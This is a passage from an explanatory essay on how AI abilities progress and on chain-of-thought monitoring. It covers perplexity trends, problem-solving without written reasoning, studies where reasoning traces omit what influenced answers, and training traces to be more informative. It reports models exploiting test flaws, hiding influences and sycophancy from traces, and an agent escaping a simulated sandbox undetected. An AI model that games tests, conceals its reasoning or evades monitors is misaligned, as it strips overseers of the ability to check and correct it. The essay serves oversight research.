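| Mostly longer reasoning | 1 | 4 | 85 | 52 |
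| Some of each | 3 | 1 | 65 | 65 |
| Mostly better models | 4 | 1 | 70 | 73 |

Calculation pulls ahead only if $5G + 10E > 8G + E$, which simplifies to $G < 3E$. The argument's forecast fails in the bottom row, even though both of its premises are true in this example.

Running one model at several effort levels can estimate the gains from doubling reasoning length (10 points for calculation and 1 for opinions) but not the gains from each new generation (5 and 8). Comparing successive models at their default settings can mix the two. If each generation also reasons for twice as long by default, calculation will seem to gain 15 points per generation and opinions 9, with no way to tell how much came from the extra reasoning. Separating the two effects takes at least two generations, each run at the same two reasoning lengths, which should be measured in tokens rather than effort labels.

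The straight lines are a simplification. Scores can't pass 100, so a forecaster working with real data would do better to fit the log-odds, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, where $p$ is the share of correct answers. A newer model may also gain more from each doubling, which would require another term in $G \times E$. Points on two tests are also not the same unit. Going from 90% to 99% removes nine tenths of a model's errors, while going from 40% to 49% removes 15% of them, so which ability improves faster can depend on the scale.

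### Perplexity and the recent fall in loss

The generation slope combines everything that differs between one model and the next. To isolate the contribution of pretraining, researchers can measure how well a base model, meaning a model before any further training, predicts text it has not seen. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The model reads the first three words, and the researcher notes the probability it gives to "chocolate". Doing this for all $N$ tokens in a text and averaging the negative logarithms gives the log-perplexity, also called the loss:

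$$-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ln p(\text{token}_i \mid \text{earlier tokens}).$$

A model's log-perplexity is lower when it predicts text better. If the model gives three successive tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.8, its log-perplexity on them is (0.69 + 1.39 + 0.22) / 3, or about 0.77.

In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), argues that AI companies should adopt log-perplexity as a shared yardstick. Pachocki thinks the methods developers apply after pretraining mostly make use of intelligence that comes from learning to predict text. On a fixed set of OpenAI's own code, GPT-3.5 had a log-perplexity of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. A model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics, and Pachocki expects further transformative abilities between 0.70 and 0.68. Chain-of-thought reasoning does not reduce a model's perplexity,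 so the measure tracks progress that does not come from longer reasoning.

In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, written for METR, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to the log-perplexity of OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5. Log-perplexity fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast. A drop from GPT-4's 0.91 to 0.76 would take nearly seven years at the earlier rate and less than one at the later rate.

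The exact multiple is uncertain, since other ways of fitting the trend give between four and ten. Part of the steepness comes from how little the loss had fallen before. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), a post on the blog Don't Worry About the Vase, notes that GPT-5.2 was barely better than GPT-4 on this measure, almost three years later. Apart from the larger GPT-4.5, nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that period therefore came from later training and the shift to reasoning models. This is some of the best evidence that reasoning drove progress for a while but no longer does so alone.

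gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, offers an ordinary explanation for the sudden drop. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved its problems and applied two years of accumulated research at once. If so, the recent slope is partly a one-off recovery, and extending it for several years would produce forecasts that are too optimistic. Anthropic's loss also appears to have fallen faster in 2026, but less clearly, and it had kept falling in the years when OpenAI's was nearly level.

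The measurement is also open to doubt. OpenAI changed its tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, the set of held-out code is small, and newer models train on more code, which could improve their predictions of code without improving much else. *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* (Ivanov, 2026) provides some reassurance on the last point, because it found that perplexities on web text, code and miscellaneous data were strongly correlated across open-weight models, and that the choice between them hardly changed the results.

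Better text prediction should help recall most directly, since a model acquires most of its knowledge in pretraining. It may also help models predict opinions, since base models did better than instruction-trained ones in SimBench when people disagreed strongly. A better base model could capture more accurately how people differ, then lose some of that accuracy in later training. This remains a guess, because neither OpenAI's figures nor Anthropic's break the gains down by ability.

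### Solving problems without written work

Pretraining raises no-CoT capability, which is what a model can do when it must answer without written reasoning. Wang, Low and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) found in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* that models reason better without a chain of thought when their base model has lower perplexity. Some architecture changes also raise no-CoT capability.

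*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), describes tests in which models had to solve mathematics problems without writing any working. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, compared with about 6 minutes for the best earlier models. The fuller technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), concludes that many of the properties that make AI systems easy to oversee are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected.

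The minutes estimate how hard the problems are for people, not how long the model takes. A 40-minute problem doesn't necessarily require seven times as much computation as a 6-minute one, because a student might spend most of the time looking for an idea that the model produces immediately.

Contamination could also inflate the result. If the training data included the problem or a similar one, the model might recall the answer instead of working it out, and a newer model is usually more likely to have been trained on any given problem. Memorised answers would matter more in this test than in one that allows written reasoning, because a model can produce them without any steps. Testing on problems written after the model's training ended would give a more accurate measure.

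GPT-6 Astra may also differ from earlier models in its architecture. The newsletter Latent Space calls it "lightly looped", so it may do more computation per token before it writes anything. That would mean some of the jump came from the architecture rather than from better pretraining. But Pachocki has said that Astra's depth is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. If that's right, the extra depth can't be very large, and most of the improvement would have to come from using similar depth much better.

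draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, goes further than Wang, Low and colleagues and concludes that improvements in perplexity consistently lead to gains in no-CoT capability. The two are strongly correlated across models, but newer models also have different architectures and later training, so a correlation alone does not show how much each contributed. draganover asks every leading company to publish both numbers for its models. That would help, especially for models that share an architecture.

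This evidence partly weakens and partly supports the argument about uneven progress. Models can now do some mathematics in one pass that used to require written reasoning, so progress does not depend on longer chains alone. But researchers tested only mathematical abilities here. Calculation seems to have gained from better pretraining as well as from longer reasoning, and if pretraining helps it as much as it helps social inference or taste, the gap between calculation and those abilities will still widen. In the worked example, this would mean raising the 5 to 8 or more, after which calculation leads whenever reasoning gets any longer. Comparable no-CoT tests of preference prediction and theory of mind, run on the same series of models, would show whether this is happening.

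### Objections to perplexity as a yardstick

Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, agrees in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that loss is a good research tool and can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. But Kaplan objects to basing limits on AI development on loss, because it misses much of what makes models capable, developers could easily game it, and limiting it would push them towards more reinforcement learning. On the first point, Kaplan reports that large-scale reinforcement learning greatly improved Anthropic's models on measures such as Epoch's index with almost no change in loss.

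Ivanov's analysis of 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026 supports this. It predicts each model's ECI score from its release date and its base model's log-perplexity. At a fixed perplexity, scores rose by 6.9 points a year (95% confidence interval 4.8 to 9.0). The best open-weight reasoning models improved by 13.3 points a year overall, so about half of that pace would remain even if perplexity stopped improving. Ivanov is unsure whether the result applies to closed models. Companies facing a limit on perplexity would presumably put more work into other ways of improving their models.

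The same post gives an extreme example of how gaming could work. A model that never outputs the letter Z could be extremely capable, yet it would have infinite perplexity on ordinary text because it gives zero probability to some tokens that appear there.

Progress on broad benchmarks also did not accelerate when OpenAI's loss began improving faster. Neither ECI nor the index used in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR, 2026) shows a matching break. The Swedish news site Techkoll, in *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), summarises a METR research note that offers a hypothesis to explain this. According to the hypothesis, models differ both in how well they predict text and in how well they use extra output tokens, and scores on benchmarks that let models write freely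 depend on both abilities. The balance between the two has changed over time in OpenAI's models, so a large improvement in one need not produce a jump in the overall score.

The hypothesis resembles the two-slope forecast, with one slope for the base model and another for its gains from writing more. It also connects Kaplan's third objection to uneven progress. If a limit on perplexity led developers to shift effort from pretraining to reinforcement learning, abilities with plentiful checkable answers would probably keep improving, while those that depend mainly on a better base model would improve more slowly.

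### A tie on benchmarks and a gap at work

Even a good forecast of benchmark scores may not predict how useful a model is. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Epoch AI (2026) gave six recent models tasks from its own work and graded the results by hand against the standard it expects of employees. Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tie on Epoch's benchmark index, but Astra averaged 65% on these tasks, 17 points below Fable.

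None of the six models met the employee standard on any task, although two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analysing a data centre. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and had trouble picking out the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people. These weaknesses are mostly failures of judgement. A program can't easily reward good judgement, so the results fit the expectation that such abilities lag behind. They support it only weakly, because Epoch did not vary the reasoning effort to see whether more would have helped, and the tasks come from a single organisation whose graders decided what counted as good.

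Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, finds a much larger gap in data from inside two AI companies. Estimates based on benchmark scores overstate the length of task that models complete with 80% success in the companies' own work, by a factor of 33 for OpenAI and 41 for Google. These ratios can't be used to identify which abilities are missing, because their size depends on how an index score is converted to a task length, and because companies' internal tasks are messier than the self-contained ones in most benchmarks.

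Current capability indices are weighted towards tasks that researchers find easy to grade, which are often the ones where reinforcement learning works best. To predict whether models will get better at judgement, taste or social inference, forecasters therefore need a separate test of each, repeated on every new generation of models at fixed reasoning lengths.

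## Oversight that relies on reading the reasoning

Whether an ability needs written reasoning also matters for oversight. METR (2026) notes that AI companies, outside organisations and governments already use AI models to monitor other AI models. These monitors often read reasoning traces. If a model can guess what a user wants to hear without writing anything down, the trace may contain no sign of that guess for a monitor to find.

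### Traces that a model needs and traces that explain

UK AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability as how well people can tell what an AI system is doing, and whether it is working as intended, from its actions, outputs and other evidence. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) defines it in a way that is easier to measure, as how well a monitor can predict a chosen property of a model's behaviour, such as whether the model cheated or relied on a hint. Monitorability measured this way depends on the monitor as well as the model.

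A model may need written reasoning to reach its answer even when that reasoning does not reveal what shaped the answer. Suppose a model reviews loan applications and is more lenient with polite applicants. In some cases it has to write out the repayment calculation to get it right, and in others it does not.

| | Trace mentions politeness | Trace does not mention it |
|---|---|---|
| Model needs the written calculation | "Repayments come to 31% of income. That is borderline, but the applicant is courteous." | "Repayments come to 31% of income, which is acceptable." |
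| Model could decide without it | "An easy case, and a courteous applicant." | "An easy case." |

Someone checking for this bias would find it only in the traces in the middle column, and knowing that the model needed the calculation would not help.

### The case for reading traces

The best-known argument for this kind of oversight comes from Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, a position paper by researchers from most of the leading AI companies and several safety organisations. It has three steps:

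1. The most severe harms, such as long-running sabotage, probably require difficult planning.
2. A transformer has a fixed number of layers, so a long enough series of reasoning steps must pass through the text it writes.
3. Models learn to write from human language, so by default people can understand that text.

A monitor should therefore be able to read at least part of the reasoning behind a severe harm. The paper calls this the necessity to think out loud. Models also often write out reasoning they could manage without, which the paper calls a propensity to think out loud. Some have written "Let's hack" before exploiting a flaw in a test. Reinforcement learning usually rewards the final answer rather than the trace, so the trace can contain intentions that training would discourage the model from stating in its answer.

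Korbak and colleagues do not know how much of monitoring's success so far comes from models needing to write out their reasoning and how much from their tendency to do so. The difference matters because a model could lose that tendency without becoming less capable. They also acknowledge that the need to write out reasoning guarantees only that some of it appears in the text, so the incriminating part may be missing. Some harmful actions may need little reasoning, especially once people routinely trust AI systems with high-stakes tasks.

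Results from 2026 partly support the argument. OpenAI reported in September that the risk of GPT-6 Astra escaping its trace monitors may be largely limited to tasks that need less reasoning. But the range of such tasks is growing, because newer models can solve harder problems without written work. The news site The Stack quotes OpenAI as saying that Astra often writes shorter traces, which contain less of the evidence a monitor needs. The position paper had called for developers to publish monitorability results for their models. OpenAI's chief scientist co-wrote it, as Constantin (2026) notes in *Astra appears to think without showing its work*.

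### Does a flat return mean an uninformative trace?

The findings on social inference suggest a more specific worry:

1. If written reasoning does not improve an ability, a model can use that ability without writing anything down.
2. Judging what a reader believes or wants may be such an ability.
3. A model could therefore shape its answer to suit or mislead a reader, and its trace might not mention the judgement behind it.

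The first premise holds only if the model does equally well with no reasoning. Many results that show no change compare low effort with high effort, so the model may still need a short trace. An unchanged average can also hide large changes, as o3-mini's did on true and false beliefs. If a model fails a task both with and without reasoning, its unchanged score does not show that it has a hidden ability.

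The second premise is plausible for desires and intentions, where reasoning helped little or not at all, but much less plausible for nested beliefs. Most of that evidence is also about characters in stories. Judging the person who will read the answer is a different task, which could be easier or harder.

Even if both premises are true, the trace may still be informative, because being able to do without written reasoning is different from not writing it. A trace adds no new evidence about the outside world, but it can tell an overseer a great deal about the model. If $X$ is the prompt, $Z$ the trace and $O$ the model's answer, the trace's information about the answer is

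$$I(O; Z \mid X),$$

which can be large even when reasoning does nothing for accuracy. Suppose a model has to guess which of two paintings a stranger will prefer. It picks each one half the time and is right half the time, with or without reasoning. If every trace argues for the painting the model then picks, an overseer can predict the pick perfectly from the trace. The return to reasoning is zero, but the trace provides one full bit of information about the answer, the most possible with two equally likely options.

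Someone can predict a model's answer without knowing what caused it. The model might pick whichever painting comes first in the prompt and then make up an argument about colour. After a user made a wrong suggestion, traces sometimes contained invented facts that supported it, so a persuasive trace can also hide what really influenced the answer.

A model may need written steps to plan around a judgement that it made without them. An assistant negotiating a contract over thirty emails may need only a single pass through the model's layers to guess that the other side is in a hurry. To use that guess, it has to decide which offers to hold back, and it has to keep its figures consistent across emails. This takes more working memory than the guess did, so the guess is more likely to appear in the written reasoning as a reason for the plan.

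The worry is most serious for sycophancy, biased judgements and misleading emphasis, because a model can produce these in one short answer without such a plan.

### Longer reasoning is usually easier to monitor

OpenAI researchers tested how reasoning length affects monitoring in *Monitoring Monitorability* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2025). They built 13 evaluations of three types:

- Intervention tests change something in the prompt, such as adding a hint, and ask whether a monitor can tell from the trace why the answer changed.
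- Process tests use problems with only a few possible solutions and ask which steps the model took.
- Outcome tests ask a monitor to predict something that researchers can check independently, such as whether the model cheated on a coding task.

Their measure, g-mean², multiplies the share of true cases the monitor catches by the share of other cases it clears. A monitor that catches 80% of cheating and clears 90% of honest runs scores 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. One that flags everything scores 1 × 0 = 0. Penalizing false alarms matters when comparing traces of different lengths, because a longer trace gives a monitor more chances to find something that looks suspicious.

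Models that reasoned for longer were generally easier to monitor. In almost every setting, reading the reasoning trace worked much better than reading only the model's actions and final outputs. Weak monitors gained more from reasoning longer themselves when they could see the monitored model's trace.

OpenAI found that an operator could run a smaller model at higher effort, instead of a large model at low effort, and get similar ability with better monitorability. Doing so takes more computation and sometimes slightly reduces ability, which the researchers call a "monitorability tax". They trained each model in this comparison only once, so some of the differences between sizes may be due to chance.

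Models can also do extra reasoning after they answer. The researchers asked models follow-up questions, such as whether they had used a hint in a meaningful way. Reading their reasoning about these questions made monitoring more accurate, especially when the original reasoning effort was low. Reading only their replies helped less.

Extra reasoning may therefore be useful even where it does not improve accuracy. The study does not test this directly, because it reports monitorability across many tasks rather than only on those where accuracy stays flat. Measuring accuracy and monitorability together on questions about desires or opinions, at several effort levels, would show whether extra reasoning still improves monitorability there.

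One result suggests it may not always hold. Monitorability was very low on Scruples, a test of whether traces reveal reasoning about sycophancy. We would expect this if the worry about social judgement is correct, but OpenAI did not check whether the models needed written reasoning to give those answers.

The models in these tests date from 2025 or earlier. In two of OpenAI's large reinforcement learning runs, monitorability rose at first and then stayed about level. More recently, Wang, Low and colleagues found that reinforcement learning can increase a model's control over what it writes in its reasoning, and they expect models to become harder to monitor as they improve. Longer reasoning still seems to make monitoring easier. The Chinese news site 凤凰网科技 reports in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026) that AISI found recent models were better than earlier ones at leaving something out of their reasoning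 when told to, but struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words.

### A diagnosis that needed written reasoning

Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026), in *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*, found that traces a model needs do not always reveal the main influences on its answer. This makes the necessity argument much weaker. The main experiments used Qwen3-8B. In one task, the model read a patient's record, with 22 details such as age, sex and laboratory values, and chose among ten thyroid conditions.

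To measure the influence of the patient's sex, the researchers deleted the sentence that stated it and compared how often the model gave the right diagnosis. They sampled up to 2,000 traces for each version of a record. If $p_1$ is the share of right answers with the sentence and $p_0$ the share without it, then at least

$$R = \frac{p_1 - p_0}{p_1}$$

of the right answers with the sentence must have depended on it. If the model is right 50% of the time with the sentence and 40% without, $R$ is 20%. The true share could be higher, because the patient's sex may also have influenced answers that the model would have got right anyway.

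A second model then checked what share of the traces used the patient's sex in their reasoning, not counting those that only repeated it from the record. The monitorability score is that share divided by $R$, capped at 1. In the example, if 1% of traces used the patient's sex, the score would be 0.01 / 0.20 = 0.05.

Bürger and colleagues also limited the analysis to cases where the model had less than a 1% chance of giving the right diagnosis without a trace, so it could not have settled on the answer first and used the trace only to justify it. In these cases, the patient's sex influenced at least 19% of the right answers, and an entry about thyroxine, a thyroid hormone, influenced at least 24%. The traces almost never mentioned either influence, and both scores were close to zero. In a second medical task, with 48 possible diseases, the traces also mostly left out the patient's age and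 sex.

A patient's sex can be relevant to a diagnosis, and these influences made the diagnosis more accurate, so they are not evidence of prejudice. But someone who read the traces to find out whether the patient's sex mattered would have reached the wrong conclusion, which is a problem for oversight.

The model may have done the difficult reasoning in writing and then adjusted the answer for the patient's sex in a single pass. To test this, the researchers took traces written without the patient's sex and stopped each one where the model had settled on an answer. They then added the sex to the prompt while keeping the earlier reasoning fixed. This changed the answer only about 7% as much as giving the model the information from the start, or about 14% as much for the thyroxine entry.

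Most of the influence therefore worked by changing the reasoning. For example, it may have made the model take one laboratory result more seriously than another, although the study doesn't establish how it worked. This makes the contract example less reassuring, because even if the assistant writes out its full plan, its guess about the other side may affect every step without appearing in any.

Bürger and colleagues suggest that a trace will reveal an influence when the model has to spend many consecutive steps on it. They point to earlier work by Emmons and others, which probably met this condition and found almost perfect monitorability. If they are right, traces should reveal a model's reasoning about nested beliefs more reliably than its quick impression of what someone wants.

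The study covers four models with at most 31 billion parameters, and only harmless influences. Its scoring method does not penalise false claims of influence, so a model that listed every detail as important would score perfectly. This flaw would not explain the failures, though, because the traces mentioned too little.

Background details may be harder to monitor than direct instructions. *Chain-of-Thought Monitoring Can Be Unreliable in Implicit-Influence Settings* (Duzan and Stickland, 2026) compared the two in seven reasoning models, using multiple-choice questions, ratings, coding and other tasks. Monitors could usually tell when an instruction had influenced an answer, but they often missed the influence of a detail that the prompt did not tell the model to use, such as a patient's sex or wording that suggests what a user hopes to hear.

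They also tested guidance that a developer might add to reduce bias. The guidance made the influence harder to find in the traces but did not remove it, so a developer who read only the traces would have thought the guidance had worked.

### Training for monitorability

Developers can also train models to write more informative traces. In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) reward a trace for how much information it gives about the model's own output, the quantity $I(O; Z \mid X)$ from the paintings example. The model writes several traces for the same prompt, each followed by an output. A trace earns a high reward if its output is much more likely after that trace than after the others.

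Suppose there are two traces, and the first ends in the answer "yes". The model gives "yes" a probability of 0.8 after the first trace and 0.2 after the second, so the average is 0.5. For a one-token answer, the first trace's reward is

$$\ln\frac{0.8}{0.5} \approx 0.47.$$

If "yes" were equally likely after both traces, the reward would be $\ln 1 = 0$, because reading the trace would not help anyone predict the answer.

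A model might earn this reward by inventing a private code that links its traces to its answers. To discourage this, the training also penalises the model for changing which outputs follow a given trace. It focuses on the least informative traces, so that a model can't do well just by improving traces that were already clear. Bakker and Anwar (2026) emphasise in their summary of the work that the method doesn't need labelled misbehaviour or a monitor during training, so the model does not learn to satisfy a particular monitor.

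The first test used GPT-OSS-120B after training that had shortened its traces. A judge model rated how complete and readable the traces were, on a scale from 0 to 4. On the science questions of GPQA-Diamond, shortening had lowered the score from 3.794 to 3.480. The new training recovered part of that loss and kept most of the savings in tokens:

| Question set | Lost monitorability recovered | Token savings kept |
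|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond | 56.3% | 80.2% |
| MMLU-Pro | 42.4% | 82.2% |
| AIME | 23.6% | 72.5% |

The gain on GPQA-Diamond is only about 0.18 points on the four-point scale because the original loss was small. The score also measures how complete the reasoning looks to a judge, who may not notice that it omits an influence such as the patient's sex.

The second test is more demanding. It started with a small Qwen2.5 model that often wrote programs that passed the visible tests but failed hidden ones, and whose traces did not reveal the problem. The researchers then measured how well a monitor could identify these programs from the traces alone.

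| Version of the model | Faulty programs caught | False alarms | g-mean² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the new training | 1.4% | 2.9% | 0.01 |
| New training | 37.4% | 3.9% | 0.36 |
| New training without the penalty | 54.5% | 20.1% | 0.44 |

The version without the penalty has the best g-mean², but it would be harder to use where faults are rare. If 100 of 10,000 programs were faulty, the monitor would catch about 55 and wrongly flag about 1,990 without the penalty. With the penalty, it would catch about 37 and wrongly flag about 386. The penalized version also solved more problems properly.

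Rewarding length alone raised the share of faulty programs the monitor caught to only 3.9%, even though the traces were about as long as those from the new training. Longer traces can help a monitor, but here the content mattered far more. Even after the new training, the monitor missed more than three in five faulty programs.

The training also helped monitors predict unsafe responses from models whose traces had not deteriorated. The training may not solve the problem that Bürger and colleagues found, because its reward links the trace to the output rather than to what influenced the output. A trace that explains a diagnosis through laboratory values could predict the answer perfectly without mentioning the patient's sex, even if it influenced the diagnosis. Repeating the deletion test on a model before and after the training would show whether the training makes such influences visible.

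### Actions, outputs and internal activations

Overseers can monitor an agent's actions as well as its reasoning. Taylor and colleagues describe monitors that review an agent's tool calls and outputs, its chain of thought, or both. Actions are useful evidence because they do not depend on the model's account of itself. For example, a log can show that an agent deleted a file even if its chain of thought never mentions the file.

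Monitoring actions has become less reliable in some tests. A pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped AISI's least protected simulated sandbox without triggering an alarm in 45% of the attempts it carried out, compared with below 15% for earlier models, 凤凰网科技 reports. A sandbox is an isolated environment that limits what an agent can do. The monitor had access only to the actions, and the developer's safeguards were off. The 45% excludes the 64% of runs in which the model refused to try. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complex actions, so difficulty seems to help this kind of monitoring too.

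Final answers usually contain less evidence of what influenced a model than its reasoning traces do. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) studied open-weight models given misleading hints and found that a monitor reading only the answers would miss 55.4% of the cases in which the trace acknowledged a hint's influence. In only 0.5% of cases did the answer mention the hint when the trace did not. In another 11.8%, neither acknowledged the influence, so finding it would require looking inside the model.

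One way to do that is with a probe, a classifier trained on internal activations, like the one used to detect unanswerable questions in Qwen3 models. A probe could in principle also detect a judgement about the reader that the model never writes down. But training one usually requires labelled examples, and unwritten judgements are hard to label. The training by Anwar and colleagues also made probes better at predicting unsafe behaviour, so the same training can produce both clearer traces and better probes.

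Overseers can also change one detail of a request and compare the answers, as Bürger and colleagues did with the patient's sex. To check for flattery, they could give a model the same essay many times, with the writer sounding proud of it in half the prompts and doubtful in the other half. If the grades differ between the two halves, the writer's attitude affected them, even if the traces never mention it. This test works even for abilities that need no written reasoning. Overseers have to run it before deployment or on a sample of requests, because it requires many runs and cannot show whether the writer's attitude changed any particular grade.
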